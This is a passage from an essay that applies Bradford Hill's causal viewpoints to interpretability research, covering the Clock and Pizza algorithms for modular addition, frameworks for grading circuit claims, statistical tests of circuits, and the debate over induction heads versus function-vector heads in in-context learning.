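Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and showed that similar networks can learn a different one. They trained networks to add numbers modulo 59. A transformer with ordinary attention, like the one Nanda and colleagues used, learned the Clock. A transformer with constant attention, which gives every position the same weight, learned the other algorithm, which they named the Pizza.

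The Pizza also puts numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between a and b instead of adding their angles. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. This works badly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet. For a single circle, the two algorithms give these scores:

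Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

In the Pizza formula, the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b, but in the Clock formula it doesn't. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle at a time in the constant-attention network, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences, as the Pizza formula predicts. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula about 75%.

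A formula for the wrong algorithm can therefore explain three quarters of what a network does. If a network followed the Pizza formula exactly, the Clock formula would explain 8/π², or 81%, of the variance. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues found is too high for a network that uses only the Pizza algorithm. This supports their account, but it became clear only when there was a rival algorithm to compare. Much of their other evidence, including the circles, the periodic neurons and the reliance on a few frequencies, would look similar in a Pizza network.

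The Clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which the MLP neurons can easily compute. Someone with this independent background knowledge could have expected the network with constant attention to avoid the Clock.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. On their account, each neuron picks out numbers that are close together on some rearrangement of the circle, and neurons with different frequencies together single out the answer. They found this pattern in MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. Both groups may be right at different levels of detail. But the abstract algorithm covers both formulas, so we can't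 use it to predict whether the correct answer's score will depend on a − b.

The Fourier account was testable because it gave a number for every input and every possible answer, and the task was small enough to check them all. Accounts of language circuits are rarely so exact, but they can still rule out some results. For example, if the heads that detect a repetition pass on the repeated name's position but not its identity, changing only the identity should have little effect. Wang and colleagues confirmed this by patching.

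### Analogies with other networks and with brains

After thalidomide, Hill would have accepted weaker evidence against a new drug in pregnancy. Researchers have found similar components in several model families, so if a head in a new model seems to copy names, a researcher can reasonably take that idea seriously from the start. She should still test it, because anyone who saw circles in the constant-attention network and inferred the Clock algorithm by analogy would have been wrong.

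Analogies between tasks have had mixed results. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) used the explanation of how networks perform modular addition to study whether they learn similar algorithms for other operations. According to McCracken and colleagues, it proposed a general algorithm that also covered combining permutations (reorderings of a list). Another team then examined networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and found a different mechanism.

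The analogy with addition turned out to be right for multiplication, although it had looked false. Earlier work suggested that networks multiplying modulo a prime used all frequencies, not just a few. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this result to the choice of mathematical tool. Every nonzero number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number, so multiplying two numbers means adding their exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1. When the analysis used the version of the Fourier transform that suits multiplication, only a few frequencies stood out, and the network was again adding on circles. In both cases the analogy provided a hypothesis, as Rothman and Greenland said it could, but researchers had to look inside the networks to test it.

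The analogy between ablation and brain lesions is looser than Hill's comparison of one drug with another, because a transformer and a brain have much less in common. A stroke damages whatever tissue the blocked vessel supplied, and the brain may then reorganise for months, whereas an ablation changes exactly the components the researcher chose and the weights stay fixed. Backup heads may resemble a brain's recovery, but they respond within a single run, without learning. The analogy can suggest useful tests, such as double dissociation, but it isn't evidence for any particular circuit.

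Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues note that neuroscientists had problems when they inferred a mental process from activity in a brain region, because one region can take part in many processes. Someone would make the same mistake if they saw a Name Mover Head become active on an unfamiliar prompt and concluded that the model must be choosing between names.

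## Combining the viewpoints into a verdict

A researcher who applies all nine viewpoints to a circuit will usually get mixed results. For example, the effect might be large and recur across prompts, but also harm unrelated tasks. Hill gave no rule for turning mixed results into a verdict. Epidemiologists still disagree about whether there should be such a rule, and interpretability researchers have begun to propose their own.

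### How the list became a checklist

Hill called his viewpoints features to consider, but many readers used them as criteria. In *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality*, Höfler suspects that if Hill had never published, scientists would have misread some other paper in the same way. In his experience, they follow recommendations that offer easy guidance and ignore those that call for complex action.

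Höfler also objects to the list itself, arguing that seven of the nine viewpoints, all except strength and experiment, rely on a theory of the whole causal system. If a viewpoint depends on eight assumptions about that system, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all eight are right is 43%. Höfler concludes that in a very complex system, deciding whether to apply a viewpoint is little better than tossing a coin.

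This objection is mainly about parts that the investigator can't check. A language model has far more parts than any epidemiologist's causal diagram, but a researcher can ablate a circuit and measure performance on other tasks directly. The objection is stronger for plausibility and coherence, where researchers are unsure what a component's activity means.

Rothman and Greenland would drop criteria altogether and treat causal inference as "an exercise in measurement of an effect". For a circuit, that would mean reporting how much an ablation changes the behaviour, with a realistic margin of error. This is good advice for the claim that intervening on the circuit changes the behaviour. It helps less with the claim that the circuit is the mechanism the model ordinarily uses, because measuring a single effect can't establish that.

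In *Etiological Explanations*, Dammann (2020) defends the viewpoints as a way of comparing explanations. He draws on the philosopher Ted Poston, who holds that a person has justification for a belief if it belongs to a good explanatory system that beats every competitor. On this view, "smoking causes cancer" should explain a dose-response gradient better than rival hypotheses do. Dammann also values evidence that is error-independent, meaning that a fault in one piece would not undermine the others. For example, if the surveys of smokers turned out to be confounded, chemists would still have found carcinogens in the smoke.

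The philosopher Erik Olsson objects that no useful measure of coherence guarantees that a more coherent account is more likely to be true. Dammann replies that epidemiologists are looking for the explanation that leads to the most fruitful action, and he admits that this changes the standard. Olsson's objection is harder to dismiss for neural networks, since even a tiny XOR network had thousands of interpretations that fitted its activations. Comparing an explanation with its rivals is the more useful part of Dammann's proposal. For instance, the Clock formula's fit to the Pizza network looked poor only when compared with the Pizza formula's fit.

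Dammann would like to build the viewpoints into software like ECHO, Paul Thagard's program for scoring how well hypotheses and evidence fit together. Thagard gave ECHO the evidence from the two trials of Claus von Bülow, whom prosecutors accused of injecting his wife with insulin. The program accepted the accusation on the evidence from the first trial and rejected it on the evidence from the second, as the juries had. This agreement is weak support for the program because Thagard knew both verdicts when he encoded the evidence. Dammann says nobody will know whether such a program would improve on Hill's informal list until someone tries it.

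### Weights from known carcinogens

Another approach uses cases that experts have already classified to estimate how much weight each viewpoint should get. In *A weight of evidence approach to causal inference*, Swaen and van Amelsvoort (2009) judged 159 agents on all nine viewpoints. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had classed each agent as either an established or a probable human carcinogen. Swaen and van Amelsvoort used discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best separates two groups. Strength, consistency and experiment had the most influence, and the weighted sum matched the agency's classification for 130 of the 159 agents (82%).

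Always guessing the larger group would have been right for at least 80 agents, so the viewpoints did provide information. But the comparison group consisted of probable carcinogens, not harmless substances. The weights therefore show which viewpoints help separate a very strong case from a fairly strong one, and these may not be the viewpoints that help tell a cause from a coincidence.

The exercise is also circular, because the agency's experts consider much the same things when they classify an agent. They usually put an agent in the top group because studies of people have found a convincing and consistent association, so the analysis may mostly have recovered the experts' habits. It would still help someone predict the agency's decisions or make its reasoning more transparent.

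Interpretability researchers would have even more trouble than epidemiologists finding settled cases. They know the true circuits in transformers compiled from a program, but nobody has shown that trained networks resemble these closely enough for the weights given to each viewpoint to carry over. If they used published circuits instead, they would learn which kinds of evidence persuade reviewers rather than which kinds show that a circuit is correct.

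### Counting one fault as two pieces of evidence

Adding up the viewpoints can badly mislead, even when each is weighted well. Imagine 1,000 claims that a circuit is specific to some task, of which 200 are true. A large ablation effect appears for 160 of the 200 true claims (80%) and 160 of the 800 false ones (20%), so it is four times as common among true claims. A smooth dose-response curve also appears for 160 true claims and 160 false ones.

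By Bayes' rule, a researcher multiplies the prior odds by how much more common the evidence is when the claim is true:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(evidence | true) / P(evidence | false)

The prior odds are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. After she sees a large effect, she multiplies them by four and gets 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. If she treats the curve as independent evidence, she multiplies by four again and gets 4 to 1, or 80%.

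But general damage to the network can produce both results. Suppose that 120 of the 160 false claims with a large effect also have a smooth curve, compared with 144 of the 160 true ones:

| | True claims | False claims | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large effect | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| Large effect and smooth curve, if independent | 128 | 32 | 80% |
| Large effect and smooth curve, actual counts | 144 | 120 | 55% |

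Once the researcher has seen the large effect, the curve is only 1.2 times as common among true claims as among false ones, so it raises the probability that the claim is true by 5 percentage points instead of 30.

A test that general damage would fail is much stronger evidence. She could measure performance on a comparable control task that the circuit should not affect. If performance holds up for 144 of the 160 true claims with a large effect, but for only 16 of the 160 false ones, then passing this test raises the probability that her claim is true to 144 out of 160, or 90%. The relevant property is Dammann's error-independence. A researcher who only counted viewpoints would give the curve and the control task the same credit.

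### Five tiers and a weakest link

The online guide Mechanistic Validity doesn't add evidence up at all. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* cites Hill's nine viewpoints as one origin of its system and GRADE's graded ratings as another. It sorts claims about circuits into five tiers:

| Tier | Main evidence it adds |
|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined claim, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement |
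| 2. Causally suggestive | Ablating the circuit does more damage than ablating random components of the same number |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The circuit is sufficient and specific, and the result recurs across prompts, ablation methods or seeds |
| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the finding holds on new prompts or in another model size |
| 5. Validated (within scope) | Researchers know what every component does, have confirmed a new numerical prediction and have tested where the mechanism stops working |

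Two verdicts fall outside this order. "Disconfirmed" is for claims the evidence contradicts, and "underdetermined" is for claims with rivals that fit the evidence equally well. The guide's example of an underdetermined claim concerns a circuit that completes documentation for computer code. The circuit may track which variable is which or just copy from a fixed position, and the published patching results fit both accounts.

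A claim must meet every condition for its tier. The guide also assesses five types of validity: whether the claimed thing is well defined, whether the measurements are trustworthy, whether the intervention caused the effect, whether the finding generalises, and whether the description matches the evidence. Each type sets a ceiling c, and the lowest ceiling decides the verdict:

highest possible tier = min(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄, c₅)

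A claim with unreliable measurements stays at "proposed", however good the rest of its evidence. Mechanistic Validity's *Dependency Order* gives a reason for this rule. Suppose swapping activations produces the response a hypothesis predicts in 48% of cases, but a random direction scores 44%. The first result is then weak evidence for the hypothesis, and repeating the test in five more models would not make it any better.

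Hill, in contrast, considered none of his viewpoints indispensable. The two positions can be reconciled because they apply to different kinds of conclusion. A high tier combines several claims, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. If the probabilities that a circuit is necessary, sufficient and specific are 95%, 95% and 50%, the probability that it is all three can't exceed 50%. Hill was judging a single claim, that A causes B, for which strong evidence of one kind can make up for weak evidence of another.

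The guide's rule goes wrong when it requires evidence that the claim does not imply. In the earlier example, two heads can each supply an answer, so ablating the second changes nothing. The claim that the second head carries the answer therefore can't be rated above "proposed", even if patching shows that this head can restore the answer on its own. Hill avoided this mistake when he accepted the meningococcus as a cause of meningitis.

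Mechanistic Validity is a website, not a paper, and readers should check its details before relying on them. It credits "knowledge neuron editing" to Meng and colleagues, who developed ROME; knowledge neurons come from separate work by Dai and colleagues. The site's pages are also inconsistent. *The Five Validity Types* places "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported" and states that no published work has reached "validated", while *Verdict Tier 5* gives that verdict to the modular addition network. One well-controlled ablation is enough for the second tier, but *Criteria* requires at least two methods to establish necessity.

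The guide's choice not to reduce a verdict to one number is still sensible. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* points out that two circuits with the same score can have quite different gaps in their evidence, and a reader who wants to run the next experiment needs to know what those gaps are. Barez and colleagues propose a similar framework with five dimensions, but concede that its thresholds may lack a theoretical basis and that evaluating all five could require too many resources in large studies.

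### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu want researchers to disclose what a causal claim depends on, and leave the verdict to readers. Under their proposal, researchers would state in the abstract whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list the identification assumptions, test or at least stress each core one, and explain what changes if it fails. For the Mary-and-John circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every relevant pathway, that patching doesn't activate a parallel one, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

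Their best argument is that a good score can't replace a list of assumptions. A patch that changes the answer may have restored the normal pathway, or it may have opened a dormant one, as in the MLP block that Makelov and colleagues studied. Testing more prompts won't show which happened. Listing the assumption that the patch restored the normal pathway at least lets readers know what to check.

The evidence that researchers neglect this is suggestive but rough. In the first audit, eight of ten papers wholly or partly treated a score such as faithfulness as if it established the causal claim. The other two were about how such scores fail. In the second audit, 19 of 30 papers did this under a strict coding rule and 26 under a permissive one. The two coders agreed on how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions in only 57% of cases, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect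 agreement). Lin and Liu attribute the low agreement to unclear papers, but an unclear coding rule or abstracts with too little information to code could explain it just as well.

They also unfairly fault Wang and colleagues for not addressing the problem of parallel pathways, which Makelov and colleagues raised a year after the circuit paper appeared. But they do anticipate the most serious objection to their own proposal, that authors may paste in standard assumptions without thinking about them, and something similar happened to Hill's list.

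Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, try to avoid this by asking for guidelines that are explicitly not definitive checklists. They propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and revise the guidelines as they learn. Their main example is the dispute about how networks combine permutations. A third paper later found that both explanations were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. Any verdict that followed the first paper would have needed revising twice. The platform would need many volunteers to check each other's work, and Lan and colleagues admit that it would be much less useful without them.

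Joshi and colleagues would match each claim to a rung of Pearl's ladder. They illustrate the rungs with refusals:

- Association: activations in a certain layer predict whether the model will refuse.
- Intervention: setting those activations changes how often it refuses.
- Counterfactual: on one particular prompt that got past the model's safeguards, a different activation would have made it refuse.

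This check catches a mistake that more data can't fix, such as inferring from a probe's success that a layer influences refusals. Joshi and colleagues add that evidence on the right rung may still fit several hypotheses, and they want researchers to say which ones.

The ladder sorts claims by kind, not by the strength of their evidence, so a careless ablation on ten prompts is on the same rung as a careful one on ten thousand. A researcher therefore needs a separate way to judge the quality of the evidence, and also needs to state what the result applies to. *FlyHack* (2026), which tested mechanistic claims in a model of the fly's visual system, recommends naming the model family, the intervention, the way of representing the circuit and the particular trained network.

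### Testing circuits statistically

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the idea of a good circuit into three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt.
- Independence: after the circuit is gone, the remaining model's score should have no statistical relationship with the full model's score.
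- Minimality: no edge in the circuit should be unnecessary.

Shi and colleagues' minimality test uses random paths as a control. To estimate how much an unnecessary edge matters, they add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the added edges and measure the change. They repeat this many times, then look for edges in the original circuit whose removal matters no more than removing the added ones.

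The tests covered six circuits. The two written into a network by hand behaved as expected. The other four had been found in trained transformers. Of these, the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences, passed two tests, and the circuit for code documentation passed minimality. For two circuits, removing 20% of the edges had little effect on how well they approximated the model. A more lenient set of tests compared the circuits with random ones and found that, on the whole, the circuits were far from random.

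Each of these tests specifies in advance what would count against the circuit, which is a great advantage. But passing or failing can mean less than it seems. The equivalence test used a tolerance of 0.1, so the circuit's logit difference should exceed the model's on between 40% and 60% of prompts. A circuit that kept 99% of the model's logit difference on every prompt would fail because it would never exceed the model's, while one that was far too high on half the prompts and far too low on the other half would pass. In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit also passes unless the data show that it is imperfect. A small sample therefore makes passing easier, and with enough prompts almost any real circuit should fail.

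Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, deals with a different problem, which is that researchers often look at results as they arrive and stop when they like what they see. An ordinary confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of runs beforehand. For a score between 0 and 1, the number needed for a margin of error ε, with probability δ of being wrong, is at most

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

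A margin of error of 0.05 at 95% confidence takes 738 runs if the number is fixed in advance. Asiaee's simplest alternative stays valid however often the researcher checks the results, because it divides the 5% risk of error among all the possible stopping points. Its margin after 738 runs is about 0.11, roughly twice as wide. A more elaborate version that adapts to how much the scores vary cut the number of runs needed by a factor of 10 to 30 in his experiments.

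The method also lets a researcher test likely failures more often without overstating the failure rate. Suppose a tenth of the planned interventions are difficult, and the circuit fails on 40% of those and none of the rest. The true failure rate is 4%. If she spends half of her runs on difficult interventions, the raw rate is 20%. Weighting each difficult run by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each easy one by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 gives the correct 4%.

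The method certifies an average over the prompts and interventions she chose. Asiaee notes that swapping each part of an explanation with probability 0.1 tests a milder claim than swapping with probability 0.5. A narrow interval doesn't make either the right test, and it can't show whether a patch worked through a dormant route.

Some claims also take far more work to certify than others. According to *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026), the number of runs needed grows with the inverse square of the distance between the true value and the threshold. In the formula above, shrinking this margin from 0.05 to 0.01 raises the number of runs from 738 to about 18,400. It is also much harder to prove that a circuit is the smallest sufficient one than to prove that it is sufficient. A single example proves that some circuit of at most 26 heads is sufficient, but proving that no smaller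 circuit is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller circuit, and GPT-2 small has more than 10²⁷ different sets of 25 heads. The paper does offer certificates for some classes that contain too many circuits to list.

### Judging by usefulness

Neel Nanda and other pragmatists would avoid much of this. According to Joshi and colleagues, the pragmatists' 2025 position is that researchers should pick a measurable task where success would help with an ultimate goal, and judge a method by how well it does on that task. For example, if the goal is to stop a model from lying, a good test is whether the method catches lies that the researchers planted.

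The strongest reason to agree is that explanations of features in random networks often scored about as well on internal measures as those in trained networks, although a random network would do badly on a practical task. Hill would probably have sympathised, since he put preventing disease before explaining its mechanism.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task matters only if it carries over to the real task, which depends on what the method has found inside the model. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. A lie detector, for example, could work on planted lies because it has learned some quirk of how people plant them. This is a good objection to a pragmatist who uses only one test. It is weaker against one who keeps testing under new conditions, because she may discover the failure without a theory of the mechanism. But without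 that theory, she will have less warning of failures in conditions she hasn't tried.

### How much evidence is enough?

Hill ended his lecture by discussing how much evidence is needed before acting. He would restrict a drug for morning sickness on relatively slight evidence, because wrongly restricting it would do no great harm. He would replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace on fair evidence. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people burn a fuel at home that they disliked, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar that they enjoyed.

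He did not mean that the evidence itself becomes stronger when more is at stake. People should judge it, he wrote, independently of "what hangs upon it". The stakes affect how probable a cause must be before someone acts on it. If acting brings a benefit B when the causal claim is true and does harm C when it is false, acting is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

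The threshold is 10% for a drug with B = 9 and C = 1, and 90% for an unpopular fuel with B = 1 and C = 9. Nobody can measure B and C this exactly, but even rough values show why one standard of proof can't suit every decision.

The same is true of a circuit. Suppose the large effect and smooth curve from the earlier example put the probability that the circuit is specific to its task at 55%. That is high enough to justify spending an afternoon on a control task, since little is lost if the claim is false. But suppose a developer wants to ablate the circuit in a widely used model to remove a minor bad habit. If the circuit isn't specific, ablating it will damage other abilities, and she judges that harm to be 19 times as large as the benefit. She therefore needs to be at least 95% sure that the circuit is specific, so she should not go ahead even if the control task raises the probability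 to 90%.

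## All nine viewpoints applied to induction heads

Language models can pick up a task or pattern from their prompt without any change to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that one kind of attention head, the induction head, might account for most in-context learning, even in large models. The proposal is a good case for trying out Hill's whole list because Olsson and colleagues offered several kinds of evidence, graded each one and named the confounders that worried them, and other researchers have since run many of the missing experiments.

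### Two heads and a repeated phrase

Suppose a model has read "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" and has to predict the next word. Two heads in different layers do the work:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head records at each position which word came just before it. At "sat", it records "cat".
2. In a later layer, the induction head, working at the second "cat", looks for a position with the record "cat". It finds "sat", attends to it and raises its score as the next word.

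The rule works for any words, including sequences that never occurred in training. Researchers therefore look for induction heads by giving the model a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. A head's prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires an induction head to make the model more likely to predict that token next. Since the second head uses the first head's output, an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers to do this.

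In-context learning itself is harder to define. Many researchers measure few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model completes a task after seeing a few examples, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much easier prediction becomes as the text goes on:

token-loss difference = average loss at the 50th token − average loss at the 500th token

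The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A difference of 0.4 nats means the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

### Six arguments and their nearest viewpoints

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They made six arguments and graded each by model size. These are their grades for the claim that induction heads account for the majority of in-context learning:

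| Argument | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP blocks | Large models | Nearest viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The heads form when in-context learning improves | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Temporality, consistency |
| 2. A changed architecture shifts both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional | Experiment, temporality |
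| 3. Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None | Experiment, strength |
| 4. The same heads do more abstract tasks | None | None | Plausibility | Plausibility |
| 5. The known mechanism should help prediction | Weak, mechanistic | None | None | Plausibility, coherence |
| 6. Large models resemble small ones | None | None | Analogy | Analogy |

The last column is an interpretation, because Olsson and colleagues did not organise their case around Hill's list, although two of their grades happen to use his words. None of their six arguments was designed to test specificity or dose-response.

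The best evidence came from ablations, which showed that induction heads accounted for almost all of the token-loss difference in small attention-only models. But the team did not ablate its full-scale models, so the claim about large models rested on correlation, examples and resemblance.

One head in the 13-billion-parameter model handled lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. On problems like this, the head gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right kind; it would have given them roughly 25% if it had ignored the categories. Another head matched words between English, French and German. Both heads also passed the test on random tokens, though the translation head's copying score was only 0.20, against 0.89 for a head that copied literally.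 These few examples can show that induction heads do more than copy, but not what share of in-context learning they account for.

### Temporality: the order of events in training

Hill introduced temporality by asking which is the cart and which is the horse. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* treats temporality as the only one of the nine viewpoints that a cause must satisfy in any individual case. If someone's exposure was already fixed when the disease began, the disease can't have caused the exposure. But people who fell ill before they were exposed provide no evidence about whether the exposure harms people who were exposed first.

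Within one run of a network, temporality provides almost no evidence about causation. Information passes from earlier layers to later ones, so any component that can affect the answer comes before it. The order in which heads and abilities appear during training is more informative.

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference was below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens into training. It rose to roughly 0.4 nats by 5 billion tokens and stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same period, which Olsson and colleagues called a phase change. One-layer models developed no induction heads and little in-context learning.

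In-context learning improved at about the time the induction heads formed. If it had improved long before, the heads could not have caused the improvement. Chance is also a poor explanation, because the two changes coincided in models of many sizes.

A common cause is still possible. Olsson and colleagues suggested that models might learn at this point to combine heads from different layers, which would allow both induction heads and other mechanisms to form. Ablation removes confounding within a run, but a researcher who only watches a network train is doing an observational study, which can be confounded.

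More precise timing would help only a little. The team saved its small models every 50 million tokens, or about 40 times during the change. It saved the large ones only when the number of training steps had doubled, which leaves about one snapshot between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, too few to show which change came first. But even if the heads clearly came first, a common cause could have produced both changes and affected the heads sooner. *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* mentions a similar problem with anxiety and depression, where some researchers have suspected that a shared vulnerability leads to both, instead of one causing the other.

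Changing the training is more informative than watching it. An attention head finds earlier positions by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. Olsson and colleagues altered the keys so that each head could mix in the key from one position back:

new key at position j = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

The model learns s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. With this change, a single head can match on the preceding word without help from another layer. One-layer models with the change showed the improvement they had previously lacked, and two-layer models showed it earlier. This rules out any cause tied to a fixed point in training, such as a scheduled change in the learning rate, but not some other mechanism that also benefits from easy access to the preceding word.

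Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, suggest a way to make such a test more exact. In a modified transformer trained on a minimal task, they found that the time until an induction head forms grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the context should make it take about four times as long. If the improvement in an ordinary language model were delayed by the same factor, a common cause would have to depend on context length in the same way.

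### Function-vector heads and a second measure

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with another candidate. A function vector is a pattern of activation that represents a task, such as giving a word's opposite. Adding it to a model's activations can make the model perform the task without any examples. To find the heads that carry function vectors, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples, which makes the examples useless. They then replace one head's output with its average from intact prompts:

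function-vector score = P(correct | shuffled examples, head replaced) − P(correct | shuffled examples)

Yin and Steinhardt gave every head in 12 models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, an induction score and a function-vector score. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both. But the scores were correlated, and in most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. A researcher who ablates the top 10% of heads by induction score will therefore remove many function-vector heads by accident.

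To avoid this, Yin and Steinhardt ablated each kind of head while protecting the top 2% of the other kind. They used mean ablation on up to 20% of the heads and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. Ablating induction heads had reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, but with this protection the difference nearly disappeared in models above a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head mattered about equally in the smallest model, and the gap between them widened as models grew.

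The token-loss difference showed the opposite result. In models above 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads reduced this difference more than ablating function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. Yin and Steinhardt conclude that the choice of measure explains most of their disagreement with earlier work.

Crosbie and Shutova (2025) argue the opposite in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They found that removing a small fraction of induction heads cut the gains from examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks, according to Sabry and Belz (2025) in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*. In Sabry and Belz's own 1-billion-parameter model, ablating the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered the average score on few-shot tasks by 19.5%, compared with 4.0% for random heads. Yin and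 Steinhardt's objection applies here too, because these ablations may have included heads that carry function vectors. The measurements were also noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest model raised its score by 17%.

However, Yin and Steinhardt protected the function-vector heads, so their result shows that larger models can do without heads that are good only at induction. It does not show what induction contributes in heads that score highly on both induction and function-vector measures.

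### What the loss difference leaves out

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) repeated the comparison in three 3-billion-parameter models. One was ordinary, one had grown during training by duplicating its layers, and one ran some of its layers twice. In all three, removing function-vector heads damaged few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

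They also measured the damage at each position in the text. The damage from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. This can distort a score that subtracts the loss at a late token from the loss at an early one. Suppose removing function-vector heads adds 0.30 nats to the loss at both the 50th and the 500th token, which leaves the score unchanged. If removing induction heads adds 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.20 at the 500th, the score falls by 0.15. Induction heads then look more important, even though removing them does less harm at both positions. Something like this happened in the ordinary model, where function-vector heads remained more important even for predicting later tokens. In the other two models, induction heads eventually became more important.

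### Training a model not to copy

In Yin and Steinhardt's models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared, so function-vector heads can't easily explain the early improvement. However, the researchers had only eight checkpoints. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores that later fell, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps the network learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

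Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by removing most of the reason to learn induction. Training normally penalizes a model for every token it predicts badly. They dropped the penalty for the 31.7% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted because the token and the one before it had already appeared together earlier in the text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model this way and another in the ordinary way.

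At step 5,000, the ordinary model correctly continued 93.7% of repeated random sequences, and the altered model 13.3%. A third model, trained with the same number of penalties dropped at random, scored 93.5%, so the loss of training signal alone did not cause the difference. The ordinary model had 12 heads with prefix-matching scores above 80%, while the altered model had only one and showed no phase change.

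The altered model could still do in-context learning that doesn't depend on copying. On 34 tasks where the model has to produce an answer instead of finding it in the prompt, the ordinary model averaged 20.6% and the altered one 19.5%. When the examples never included the correct answer, the ordinary model scored 15.1% and the altered one 22.1%. This second comparison probably overstates the altered model's ability, because that model had become less likely to repeat earlier text, while the ordinary model may have copied wrong answers from the examples. But the ability appeared at about the same time in both models, and function-vector heads still developed and still mattered in the altered one.

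This is good evidence against the idea that the phase change has to come first. It doesn't prove that induction heads are unnecessary, because one strong prefix-matching head remained and the altered model could still copy a little. The main result also comes from one training run of each kind, although two more seeds and a comparison at 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

Sabry and Belz did the reverse and added copying examples to the training text, in the form of random 20-token sequences, each followed by its repetition. In their two smaller models, induction heads appeared in earlier layers and were slightly more numerous, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained only on natural text did best on simple function-like tasks. Sabry and Belz describe this as more induction without more benefit. That fits the smaller models,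 but at the largest size the added examples did not produce a larger dose of induction, since the model trained on them had 6 heads with some copying ability and the natural-text model had 12.

### The completed table

| Viewpoint | Evidence in 2022 | Evidence now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | In small attention-only models, induction heads account for almost all of the token-loss difference | Above a billion parameters, removing heads that only do induction harms few-shot accuracy about as much as removing random heads | The separate contribution of induction in heads that do both |
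| Consistency | The phase change occurs in models of many sizes | The split between the two measures recurs in Yin and Steinhardt's 12 models and Kapl and colleagues' three | The same ablations in models much larger than 7 billion parameters |
| Specificity | The phase change mostly affects repeated text | Training that suppresses copying leaves other in-context learning largely intact | One set of ablations scored on both copying and non-copying tasks in large models |
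| Temporality | The heads and the improvement appear together | Non-copying ability appears on time without the phase change | Closely spaced checkpoints of large models |
| Biological gradient | None | Extra copying practice gives no consistent gain | Partial ablation of the same heads at several doses |
| Plausibility | Researchers can read the mechanism from the weights of small models | Function vectors offer a plausible rival | A similar account of the abstract heads in large models |
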